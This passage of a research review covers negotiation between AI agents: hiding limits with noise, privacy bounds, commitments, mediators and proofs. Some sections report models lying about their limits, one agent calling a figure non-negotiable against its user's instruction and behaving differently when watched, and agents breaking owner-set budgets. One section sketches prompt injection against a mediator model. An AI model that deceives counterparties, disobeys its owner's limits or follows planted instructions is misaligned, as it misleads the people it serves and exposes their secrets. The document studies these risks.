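2. It draws a random amount from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it to the planned offer. The spread of the bell curve shrinks as the deadline approaches, because early noise does less harm to the final deal.
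3. If the result is above the agent's limit or below a minimum offer, the agent moves it back to that boundary. This step is called clipping.

Suppose the bicycle buyer, with a limit of 90, opens its curve at 50 and has three rounds. The noise starts from a maximum spread of 15, shrinks steadily, and never goes below 3. One negotiation might go like this:

| Round | Planned offer | Spread of the noise | Noise drawn | Offer sent |
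|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.30 | 10 | +8 | 71.30 |
| 2 | 76.70 | 5 | −4 | 72.70 |
| 3 | 90 | 3 | +2 | 90 (clipped from 92) |

A seller who saw only the first two offers would think the buyer had almost stopped conceding and would probably guess a limit far below 90.

### What the simulation found

Rani generated 3,000 negotiations of up to three rounds, with limits spread evenly between $2,000 and $8,000. Rani then used three machine-learning programs as observers to try to infer the limits. A guess counted as correct if it was within $300 of the true limit, which is 5% of the range. Always guessing the middle of the range would be correct about 10% of the time.

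Without noise, the observers guessed correctly in 82% to 83% of cases. With a maximum spread of 0.25, where 1 is the whole range of limits, they guessed correctly in 33% to 40%. The number of correct guesses therefore fell by more than half; the 43–50% reduction Rani reports is in percentage points. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97% to 90.4%, and the talks took about 43% longer.

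The observers had trained on negotiations without noise, so some of the drop in their accuracy may reflect their unfamiliarity with it. To check this, Rani let a neural network adapt to the noisy offers, and its accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 34.1%. This is limited evidence that noise works against observers that adapt, because a random forest that had not adapted scored 40.2%. A counterparty that trained its best method on noisy offers might do better than any of these observers.

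A second test varied the amount of noise. The last column converts Rani's average prices into the saving on each completed deal for a buyer with a limit of $5,000:

| Maximum spread | Correct guesses | Deals reached | Price as a share of the limit | Buyer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 83% | 97.0% | 0.890 | $550 |
| 0.05 | 68.5% | 93.2% | 0.889 | $555 |
| 0.10 | 56.5% | 91.2% | 0.900 | $500 |
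| 0.25 | 41.5% | 91.8% | 0.908 | $460 |
| 0.50 | 30.0% | 90.5% | 0.932 | $340 |
| 1.00 | 26.5% | 90.5% | 0.954 | $230 |

### How weak the formal guarantee is

Rani calculates the privacy loss in each round, ε, by dividing the most that changing the limit could change an offer by the spread of the noise. The test sets that maximum change at 1, so a spread of 0.25 gives an ε of at least 4 per round. In the last round, the spread is at its minimum of 0.05 and ε is 20, which means a sequence of offers could be 485 million times as likely under one limit as under another. Over three rounds, the total is at least 28. Reducing ε to 1 in even a single round would require a spread as wide as the whole range of limits.

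Even these figures are too low. The usual rule for bell-curve noise includes an extra factor of about 4.8 when δ is one in 100,000, so the privacy loss ε per round would be about 19 instead of 4. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) points out that this rule assumes an ε of at most 1, so it isn't reliable here.

Rani accepts that the total may be large, but argues that it describes only the worst case, so measured accuracy is a better guide to practical protection. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) gives this some support, explaining that real attackers usually know less than the worst case assumes. The way ε is calculated can also make the protection look weaker than it is. The US Census Bureau reported an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 data, but *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees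 via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) found that the protection was as good as an ε of about 3 against an observer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate.

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that the choice of which limits count as "nearby" deserves even more scrutiny than ε itself. With the difference set at 1, Rani's guarantee treats limits of $2,000 and $8,000 as nearby. Nobody needs to hide a difference that large, and the noise might still hide smaller differences.

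Terada and colleagues give a formula that makes this possible to check. Let μ be the difference between two planned offers divided by the spread of the noise. Over several rounds, the combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squares. An observer who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms can then detect the higher limit with probability Φ(μ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For Rani's main setting, with steady concessions, steadily shrinking noise and no clipping, the results are:

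| Difference between the two limits | Detected after two rounds | Detected after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 11% | 29% |
| $1,500 | 66% | Over 99.9% |

The noise can blur a difference of a few hundred dollars, but it can't hide a difference of $1,500 from an observer who sees every round. That observer gets most of the information from the last offer, where the noise is smallest.

### The last offer gives the limit away

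Clipping makes the last offer even more revealing. The planned offer in that round is the limit itself. Half the time the noise is positive, and the agent clips the result back to exactly its limit. In another 34% of cases the noise lowers the offer by less than $300. In negotiations that reached the last round, an observer who guessed that the limit equalled the last offer would be correct 84% of the time, which is as accurate as the observers were without noise.

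The observers in the noisy test were correct in only 33% to 40% of cases, so most of the simulated talks probably ended before the last round, or else the observers missed a very simple rule. Rani does not report how many talks reached the last round. A counterparty could also reach it on purpose by refusing every earlier offer.

Clipping may also explain why the observers were still correct 26.5% of the time when the noise was as wide as the whole range. Noise that large often pushes an early offer above the limit, and the agent then sends the limit itself. A counterparty that sees the same high offer twice has almost certainly found the limit.

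Rani acknowledges that clipping offers at the true limit can reveal it. The proof of the guarantee assumes instead that the agent clips at a public ceiling above the limit, although the experiments did not do this. Clipping at the ceiling would make the guarantee valid, but the agent could then offer more than its owner is willing to pay. In the last round it would do so about half the time, unless the designer also ended the concession curve well below the limit.

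Adding noise to offers protects only against a counterparty that needs to know the limit to name a price. It does not stop a patient seller, who can wait for the last offer.

### What the noise costs the buyer

Rani reports that the noise slightly improved the agent's results, as measured by what the study calls "Nash surplus", the agreed price divided by the agent's limit. Rani at one point describes the limit as a seller's, but the offers rise towards it from below, as a buyer's do. For a buyer, a higher ratio is a worse deal. A rise from 0.890 to 0.908 means that a buyer with a limit of $5,000 pays $90 more. With the strongest noise, the buyer pays $320 more and loses over half of its saving.

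The rise probably occurs because the seller tends to accept offers that the noise has raised and refuse those it has lowered. Rani attributes the rise to clipping, but clipping can only lower offers that would have exceeded the buyer's limit. In the bicycle sale, a seller with a limit of 60 would accept the first planned offer of 63.30. If the noise adds 8, the seller accepts 71.30. If it subtracts 8, the seller refuses 55.30 and the next planned offer is 76.70, so the buyer usually pays more than 63.30 in that case too.

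The missed deals seem to come mostly from noise in the last round. Even the smallest maximum spread cut the share of deals from 97% to 93.2%, while a spread twenty times as large cut it only to 90.5%. The last round's spread was 0.05 in all of these settings. Noise in that round can only lower the offer, since the agent clips anything above its limit. If the bicycle seller's limit is 88 and the buyer's last offer is 87 instead of 90, the sale fails even though both could have gained.

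If failed talks count as no saving, Rani's main results imply that a buyer with a limit of $5,000 saves about $534 per negotiation without noise and $416 with it, a drop of 22%. The noise prevents 43 to 50 correct guesses of the limit per hundred negotiations, so it is worth adding only if each correct guess would have cost the buyer more than about $250, nearly half of the saving without noise.

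How much a guess would cost depends on the counterparty. Liu's scripted counterparty takes everything once it knows the limit, so against an opponent like that the noise would save more money than it costs. The general-purpose models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested did worse as sellers when they knew the buyer's limit, so adding noise to hide it from them would only cost the buyer money. Rani's simulation doesn't settle this because its observers guessed the limit but never used their guesses to bargain.

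### What noise on offers leaves visible

Rani's agent changes only its offers, so a designer would have to add something like a fixed reply delay to cover timing, the first of the four channels.

The observers were also passive, while a real counterparty can choose its own prices and watch which ones the agent refuses. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent that estimates the other side's limit this way. It ignores the other side's offers and uses only the prices that side refuses, treating each as a bound on the limit. Adding noise to a buyer's offers doesn't disrupt this method, but a buyer that sometimes refused prices within its limit would mislead it.

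Repeated dealings weaken the noise further. If the bicycle buyer negotiates 25 times with the same limit, a seller who averages the buyer's first offers reduces the spread of the noise from 10 to 2. Rani notes that an agent must therefore limit its total privacy loss across all of its negotiations with a counterparty.

Cryptography can remove visible offers. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for firms whose files criminals have locked. The firm and the attacker each enter a limit into an encrypted joint calculation, which returns only the ransom. But that ransom is always either the firm's limit or a set fraction of it. After a deal, an attacker who knows the fraction can narrow the firm's limit to two values, which would help in a second attack.

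### Curious and secretive agents

Some counterparties may negotiate only to gather information for later. Buron, Ductor and Guessoum (2018), in *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining*, call such agents curious. A curious agent benefits even from talks that fail, so a good strategy is to keep the other side making offers as long as possible and then walk away. A secretive agent counts each offer it makes as a loss, because the offer reveals information. After many offers, a secretive buyer with a limit of 90 might pay at most 85, and it leaves sooner than an agent that cares only about the price.

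Buron and colleagues simulated pairs of these agents, averaging each result over 10,000 random draws. Under ordinary bargaining rules, secretive agents ended up worse off on average than if they had never negotiated, because failed talks revealed information and gained them nothing. Their caution still limited what others learned, and curious agents did worse against secretive agents than against agents that cared only about price.

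The researchers then tried three changes to the rules. A third party checked both limits beforehand and let a pair negotiate only if a deal was possible. Talks could last no more than 500 messages. Finally, if the talks failed, each side had to trade at its own declared limit. The bicycle buyer would pay 90, the seller would receive 60, and the remaining 30 would go to the community as a penalty.

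The check on limits turned the secretive agents' average loss into a gain of about the same size. The cap alone reduced the loss by only 9%. With all three changes, secretive agents gained about three times as much as they had originally lost, and curious agents' results fell by about a sixth. These amounts depend on the formula Buron and colleagues chose for the value of information. They also point out that an agent could still cheat by declaring a stricter limit than its real one, which would match it only with generous partners.

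Rani's noise also raised the share of failed talks from 3% to 9.6%. After each failure, the counterparty could study its record of the buyer's offers before the next negotiation.

### Hidden limits between language models

Language-model agents can miss deals just because they don't know each other's limits. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models bargain over a single item, each against a copy of itself. A profitable price always existed. In one version the agents knew only that such a price existed, and in another they knew both limits exactly.

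With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 70% of negotiations when the limits were hidden and 93.3% when they were visible. With six messages, Grok 4.7's rate rose from 80% to 100%. Each of these rates comes from 30 negotiations. But the deals became much less even. GPT-5.1's average balance score fell from the equivalent of a 70:30 split to that of a 94:6 split. Whoever made the first offer had a large advantage. With visible limits and six messages, Grok 4.7 sellers got 98.7% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did.

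These agents lost many deals by hiding their limits, but hiding them protected the side that had to respond. An owner whose agent opened as often as it responded would have gained more on average with open limits, because more deals went through. An owner whose agent always responded would probably have preferred hidden limits.

Hidden limits don't always prevent deals. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. When everyone knew the exact limits, sellers asked for more and most models' buyers offered less, so fewer bids met an asking price. Claude Opus 5.5 agents obtained 64.1% of the possible gains, compared with 94.6% when they knew only how the participants ranked.

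### Lying about the limit

An agent that bargains in words can also hide its position by misstating it. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives an example in which two countries negotiate over a river. The first country cares most about irrigation but claims that its farmers have adapted and that it now needs hydropower, which the second country values most. It can later present giving up hydropower as a sacrifice and ask for irrigation in return. Adding random noise to a price would not counter this tactic or reproduce it.

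Such deception can work without preventing a deal. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports that an agent that deceived another in a negotiation over slots got its preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% of runs ended without a deal. Persuasion and coercion led to more failed negotiations, which offset their gains.

Agents sometimes overstate a limit even when their owners have told them not to. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 2.92% of negotiations without a user present and 17.35% with one. One user described a figure as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter one, but the agent told the counterparty that the figure was non-negotiable. With a user present, agents also conceded in smaller steps in six of seven games. Smaller steps were only weakly linked to better results,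 with a median correlation of 0.18.

A false limit can also prevent a deal that both sides want. In one negotiation published by Erdogan and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.40 and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.60. The buyer offered 23.30, then 25, then 26, and each time the seller replied that the offer was below its cost. The seller had already worked out in its private reasoning that 25 would be profitable, but the buyer believed the claim and concluded that the cost was above 25. The seller rejected the final offer of 26, which would have earned it 3.60, and the talks ended without a sale.

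## Fixed limits, commitments and trusted intermediaries

An owner who can't be sure how an agent will respond to pressure can take some decisions away from it. The simplest way is to put a few lines of code between the language model and the counterparty. When the model tries to accept a price, the code compares that price with the owner's limit and blocks any deal that would lose money. This check works whatever the model does, whereas the lessons that Wang and colleagues added to their agents' prompts help only if the model follows them.

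For the bicycle seller, whose limit is 60, the check blocks a sale at 55 or at 5 and allows one at 61. Suppose a buyer has found a message that makes the model agree to anything. Without the check, the seller might lose 55 on a sale at 5. With it, the buyer can offer 50, then 55, then 60, and learn the limit from which offers are refused. The seller then gets 60, which avoids a loss but brings no gain, while the buyer gains 30.

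The owner could set the check at 70 instead, which guarantees a gain of at least 10 on any sale. But then the agent would lose a buyer who could pay only 65.

### How often agents break their limits

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models buy and sell real products, from electronics to houses. They gave buyers a budget, told sellers the wholesale cost, and instructed both to refuse any deal that broke these limits. Buyers went over budget at rates from 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B), and sellers sold below cost at rates from 0.31% (o4-mini) to 7.91% (Qwen2.5-7B). When the budget was below the seller's cost, the agents should have walked away, but Qwen2.5-7B's rate of below-cost sales reached almost 18.5%.

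In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine newer models on supply contracts. A seller with a production cost of 30 per unit and a buyer who would resell at 60 had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. Both sides again had instructions to reject unprofitable contracts. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the three weakest models made loss-making deals in 19.2% of negotiations and the three mid-range ones in 0.6%. The three flagship models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, made none.

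In 79% of the loss-making deals, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. This is an easy mistake to make. Suppose a buyer expects demand of about 40 units, give or take 10, and orders 40 for a total of 2,300. If each unit resells for 60, selling all 40 would bring in 2,400, so the contract looks profitable. But demand will sometimes fall short of 40, and the buyer can never sell more than it ordered. If demand follows a bell curve, the buyer will sell about 36 units on average, earn about 2,160, and lose about 140. The check also has to use average sales, or it will approve the same bad contract.

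Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for the weakest models and lighter monitoring for the others, but the agents in their study were not searching for each other's weaknesses. GPT-5.2 made no loss-making deals in that study, but it lost heavily to the opponent that Wang and colleagues built to find such weaknesses. Newer models can also make mistakes without facing such an opponent. Erdogan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making offers in 8.9% of negotiations when it knew only its own limit, and in none when it could see both limits. There is little reason to leave out a profit check, since it is very easy to run.

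Both studies also contain bad deals that a check would have approved. Qwen3-Max made no loss-making deals with a copy of itself, but as a seller it kept less than 9% of the surplus. In the consumer study, some buyers with budgets 20% above the retail price paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it. Buyers with larger budgets generally won smaller discounts, so an owner might get a better price by giving the agent a budget below the real one.

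### Letting a formula set the price

Nguyen and colleagues keep the language model out of pricing. In their freight system, the concession formula calculates every offer and determines whether to accept the trucking firm's price. The model, if the broker uses one, only puts the formula's output into words. The formula doesn't take messages as input, so injected instructions can't change its prices.

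The researchers base their case for this protection on the design and did not test it with injected instructions. Something still has to turn "I could do 1,950 if you cover the fuel" into a number, and if a language model does this, a trucking firm could try to make it report the wrong number. The broker can close this gap by having firms enter binding prices in a separate field. The design can also keep the limit secret if the code gives the model only the price it has to put into words, because the model can't reveal a limit it never received.

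The formula also has to work when new market data changes the broker's target rate during the talks. Suppose a broker plans to rise steadily from 1,000 to 1,030 over ten rounds and has reached 1,012 in round 4 when the target jumps to 1,100. Because the range is wider, the formula switches to a curve that concedes late, and its offer for round 5 would be only 1,010. Trucking firms would see the lower offer as bad faith. The system therefore skips ahead to round 6 on the new curve, the first round with an offer of at least 1,012, and offers 1,018.

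Nguyen and colleagues ran 115,125 simulated negotiations on invented loads. In one comparison, the broker saved 69% of the range between the lowest and highest acceptable rates when the formula set the prices, and 64% when a language model, gpt-oss-20b, chose the prices itself. The formula never lowered an earlier offer, while the model did so an average of 2.64 times per negotiation. The model reached a deal in 70% of negotiations and the formula in 64%, but that difference could be due to chance. Against the most stubborn firms, however, the model reached a deal in 33% of negotiations and the formula in only 4%.

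Firms still gained by waiting when the broker used the formula. In the largest set of simulations, the formula saved 81% of the range against firms that conceded steadily and 67% against firms that held out until the last few rounds. The researchers also tested it against trucking firms played by language models, and it reached a deal in 76% of those negotiations. The broker's messages in that test came from templates, so the experiment did not show whether a model would word the formula's offers reliably.

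### Gaining from being unable to concede

Publishing the freight formula would help a patient trucking firm, because the firm would know that waiting brings a better offer. Publishing a rule is safer when the other side gains nothing by waiting, as with MiCRO, which concedes only in reply to new offers, or an agent that never concedes.

Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that an agent with a fixed limit can gain from its rigidity. Suppose a bicycle seller will accept no less than 60 and a buyer will pay no more than 90. Any price between those limits leaves both better off than no deal. Each would rather give way than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other, so the limits alone don't settle the price. If one party can no longer retreat from a price in that range, the other will accept it to save the sale. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls the idea that "the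 power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

Suppose a seller who would accept as little as 60 publishes the code of its agent, which is programmed never to sell for less than 80, and can't change the code before the sale. A buyer with a limit of 90 can only pay 80 or leave, so it pays, and the seller gains 20 instead of the 15 from an even split. This works only if the buyer knows about the rule. If the code were secret, the buyer might hold out for a lower price until the deadline, and both would get nothing. The buyer must also believe that the owner won't step in. If the owner usually overrules the agent when a sale is about to fail, the buyer should refuse 80 and wait.

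The commitment also works only if the buyer's limit is high enough. If that limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100, half of all buyers will refuse to pay 80. The seller gains 20 from each of the others, an average of 10 per buyer. Splitting the surplus evenly with every buyer would also earn 10 on average, so the commitment gains the seller nothing and loses half the deals. If the seller knows that the buyer can pay at least 80, the commitment earns 20 every time, compared with an average of 15 from an even split.

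The buyer can use the same tactic by publishing an agent that cannot pay more than 70. The table shows what each side gains when the limits are 60 and 90, with the seller's gain first:

| | Buyer stays flexible | Buyer commits to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller stays flexible | 15, 15 | 10, 20 |
| Seller commits to 80 | 20, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the buyer and seller both commit, the sale fails and they lose the whole surplus of 30, although either commitment would have worked alone. If the buyer sees the seller's commitment first, it does best to stay flexible and gain 10. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit early, which makes it more likely that both will commit. If they choose without seeing each other's choice, then in the symmetric equilibrium each commits a third of the time, one negotiation in nine fails, and each side's average gain falls from 15 to 13.3.

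The rules of a negotiation can also bind a party. Erdogan and colleagues ran a version of their bargaining game with only two messages, so the opening offer was also the last. Being bound to that offer helped an agent much more when it knew how far the other side would go. When GPT-5.1 agents knew both sides' limits, sellers got 97.3% of the surplus in completed deals if they made the offer and 0.4% if the buyer did. When the agents knew only that a profitable price existed, the figures were 68.8% and 27.4%.

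An owner can commit an agent more gently by changing how patient it is. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly a deal lost value for each side. Buyers got 70.9% of the surplus when the instructions described a patient buyer and an impatient seller, and 40.2% when they described the opposite. Liang and Xu then assumed that each round of delay actually reduced the seller's payoff by 30%. With seven of the nine models, the seller earned most when the instructions gave that loss as only 10%. However, the buyer's agent was given the same false figure in its own instructions, and a real buyer would need some reason to believe it.

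### What no protocol can guarantee

Commitments can clash, and flexible agents can lose out to patient ones. Designers can try to avoid these problems with a protocol in which neither side gains from tactics, but the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that any such protocol involves a trade-off. When both sides pursue their own interests, no procedure can complete every worthwhile trade while also being voluntary and needing no outside subsidy. Their theorem applies when each side's limit is private and the possible limits overlap, so that nobody can be sure a worthwhile deal exists.

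To see why, imagine a platform that asks both sides for their limits and wants honest answers. A buyer will understate its limit if that lowers the price, so the platform charges it the seller's stated limit, which the buyer can't influence. For the same reason, the platform pays the seller the buyer's stated limit. In the bicycle sale, the buyer pays 60, the seller receives 90, and the platform has to supply the other 30.

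Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100. The platform then loses an average of 8.33 per negotiation. It can't recover the money with an entry fee, because a buyer with a limit of 50 or a seller with a limit of 100 expects to gain nothing and would refuse to pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that every other procedure that completes all the worthwhile trades has the same shortfall.

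A fixed price is safe from gaming but misses some trades. The platform can announce a price of 75 and let each side accept or refuse. Neither can influence the price, so each does best to answer honestly. With limits spread between 50 and 100, this captures 75% of the possible gains. If the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 70, for example, both could gain from a trade, but the buyer refuses to pay 75.

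The midpoint rule from the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, with a single round of prices, does better even though buyers bid below their limits and sellers ask above theirs. In the standard equilibrium, a buyer with a limit of 90 bids about 81 and a seller with a limit of 60 asks for about 69, so they trade at 75. But a buyer with a limit of 80 bids about 74 and a seller with a limit of 70 asks for about 76, so they miss a deal worth 10. The rule captures 84% of the possible gains. When limits are spread this way, no voluntary, self-financing procedure can do better.

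The theorem covers any parties that pursue their own interests, so it would still apply to smarter agents. Encryption can keep the parties' stated limits secret, but it gives them no reason to state those limits honestly. Learning rules that resist extraction protect a buyer over many rounds, but they do not remove the conflict in a single sale.

A designer can avoid the theorem by dropping one of its conditions. Buron and colleagues dropped voluntary trade by requiring each side to deal at its declared limit if talks failed. Sometimes the theorem doesn't apply. In the rice sales of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, every seller could accept $2.10 and every buyer could pay it, so a fixed price of $2.10 would have completed every trade.

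### An intermediary that hears both sides

A third party that knows both sides' interests can look for a better deal without passing the information on. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents traded goods that they valued differently. When GPT-6 Sol agents negotiated directly and knew only how the other side ranked the goods, they obtained 97.7% of the possible gains. When they knew the exact values, they obtained 90.8%, and they more often made counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. When a mediator received the exact values and proposed a trade that both sides could refuse, the results were nearly optimal. The researchers gave the mediator the true values, but a real mediator would have to ask the parties, who might lie.

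An information fiduciary is a third party that receives confidential information and has a duty not to use it against the person who gave it. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, reduced the incentive to lie by asking for such information after the parties had agreed on a price, when it has lost much of its bargaining value. For example, a buyer who urgently needs a website name will hide the deadline while the price is open, but can safely mention it afterwards.

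The experiment paired 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half of the conditions, the pair's agreement was final. In the other half, the language model GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately about what they wanted. It had the agreement and the record of the negotiation, but not the person's confidential instructions. A second copy of the model read both interviews and wrote a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both people accepted it.

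Both people accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs. Average satisfaction with the final deal was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 without the fiduciary, and ratings of fairness rose by a similar amount. The fiduciary left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. It mostly added terms that people had rarely included themselves, covering payment, timing and the transfer of the domain.

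Earlier software for improving settled deals was much less successful. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient agreement improved it. That software made people reopen the negotiation, while the language model wrote a complete proposal for them to accept or refuse.

The size of the real gain is uncertain. Yang and Nyarko infer from the high acceptance rate that the fiduciary routinely found agreements that helped at least one side and hurt neither, but acceptance shows only that neither person thought the new agreement was worse. Many of the added terms may have been harmless formalities, and nobody had to carry them out. The people without a fiduciary were also not interviewed, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of an interview.

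The fiduciary also does little for a party that has already agreed to a poor price. The seller who sold the bicycle for 62 might get a more convenient collection date, but the buyer has no reason to accept a higher price. The new terms can also reveal a party's circumstances. If the fiduciary proposes completing the sale within two days, the seller can guess that the buyer is in a hurry, and may remember this the next time they deal.

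Both sides have to trust whoever runs the fiduciary. Yang and Nyarko describe a legal debate over whether a company can owe loyalty to its users while also serving its shareholders. Defenders reply that fiduciary law often covers people with duties to several parties. Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker in their setting, because their fiduciary serves two people in one transaction and makes no money from their information. A commercial operator might want to use the deadlines and private valuations it collects for other purposes.

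The parties also have to trust that the model can't be tricked. The copy that conducted the interviews had little to leak, but the copy that wrote the proposal read both people's confidential answers. Somebody could plant an instruction in their own interview, telling the second copy to favour them or to include the other side's secrets in the new agreement. Both people would see the proposal before accepting it, but any secret in it would already have been revealed. The study did not test such attacks.

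### Proof of what an agent knows and of what it did

If the parties don't want to rely on an intermediary, they can ask each other's agents for proof. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) distinguishes proof of what information the seller's agent has about an item's value from proof that the agent followed its published pricing rule. The paper presents a mathematical model and does not test real agents.

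Suppose a machine is equally likely to be worth 100 or 300 to the buyer. The seller's agent has evidence that is right 78% of the time, and the buyer's agent has separate evidence that is right 72% of the time. Both owners have chosen the same fair-sounding rule, that the buyer should keep 20% of the value. If the seller's evidence points to a high value and the buyer's to a low one, the following happens:

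1. The seller's agent estimates the value at 256 and asks for 80% of that, or about 205.
2. The buyer's agent estimates the value at 156 and will pay at most 80% of that, or about 125. It refuses.
3. The seller proves that its agent followed the rule. The buyer still refuses, because it disagrees about the value.
4. The seller proves what its evidence was. The buyer combines this with its own evidence, raises its estimate to 216 and will now pay about 173. That is still less than 205.
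5. The buyer proves what its evidence was. The seller's estimate falls to 216 too, its price falls to 173, and they can trade.

Proof that the agent followed its rule is more useful when the buyer suspects overcharging. A buyer who sees a price of 205 may not know whether the agent estimated the machine's value at 256, or estimated it at 216 and charged more than the rule allows. To find out, the buyer needs proof of both the estimate and the calculation. Neither would prove that the machine is worth 256, because the evidence behind the estimate may be wrong.

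Xie also shows that proof can change the rules owners choose. In one numerical example, a seller that can't prove which rule its agent follows lets the agent charge whatever is most profitable, and the buyer protects itself by demanding 25% of the value. Once the seller can prove that its agent is following a more restrained rule, it adopts that rule and the buyer demands only 5%. The seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so the example isn't evidence of how common it would be. Proof can also hurt buyers, since a seller that can prove it has evidence of a high value may be able to charge more.

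The same kind of proof could make a commitment believable. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The bicycle seller could use one to prove that the agent's code prevents it from selling below 80, while keeping the owner's limit of 60 secret. The buyer would also need assurance that the owner could not replace the agent during the talks.

Such proofs still leave an agent's offers visible. Rani notes that one proposed negotiation system that uses these proofs leaves this problem for later work. An agent that asks for 80 throughout avoids the problem because its price never moves, but it loses every buyer who can't pay 80.
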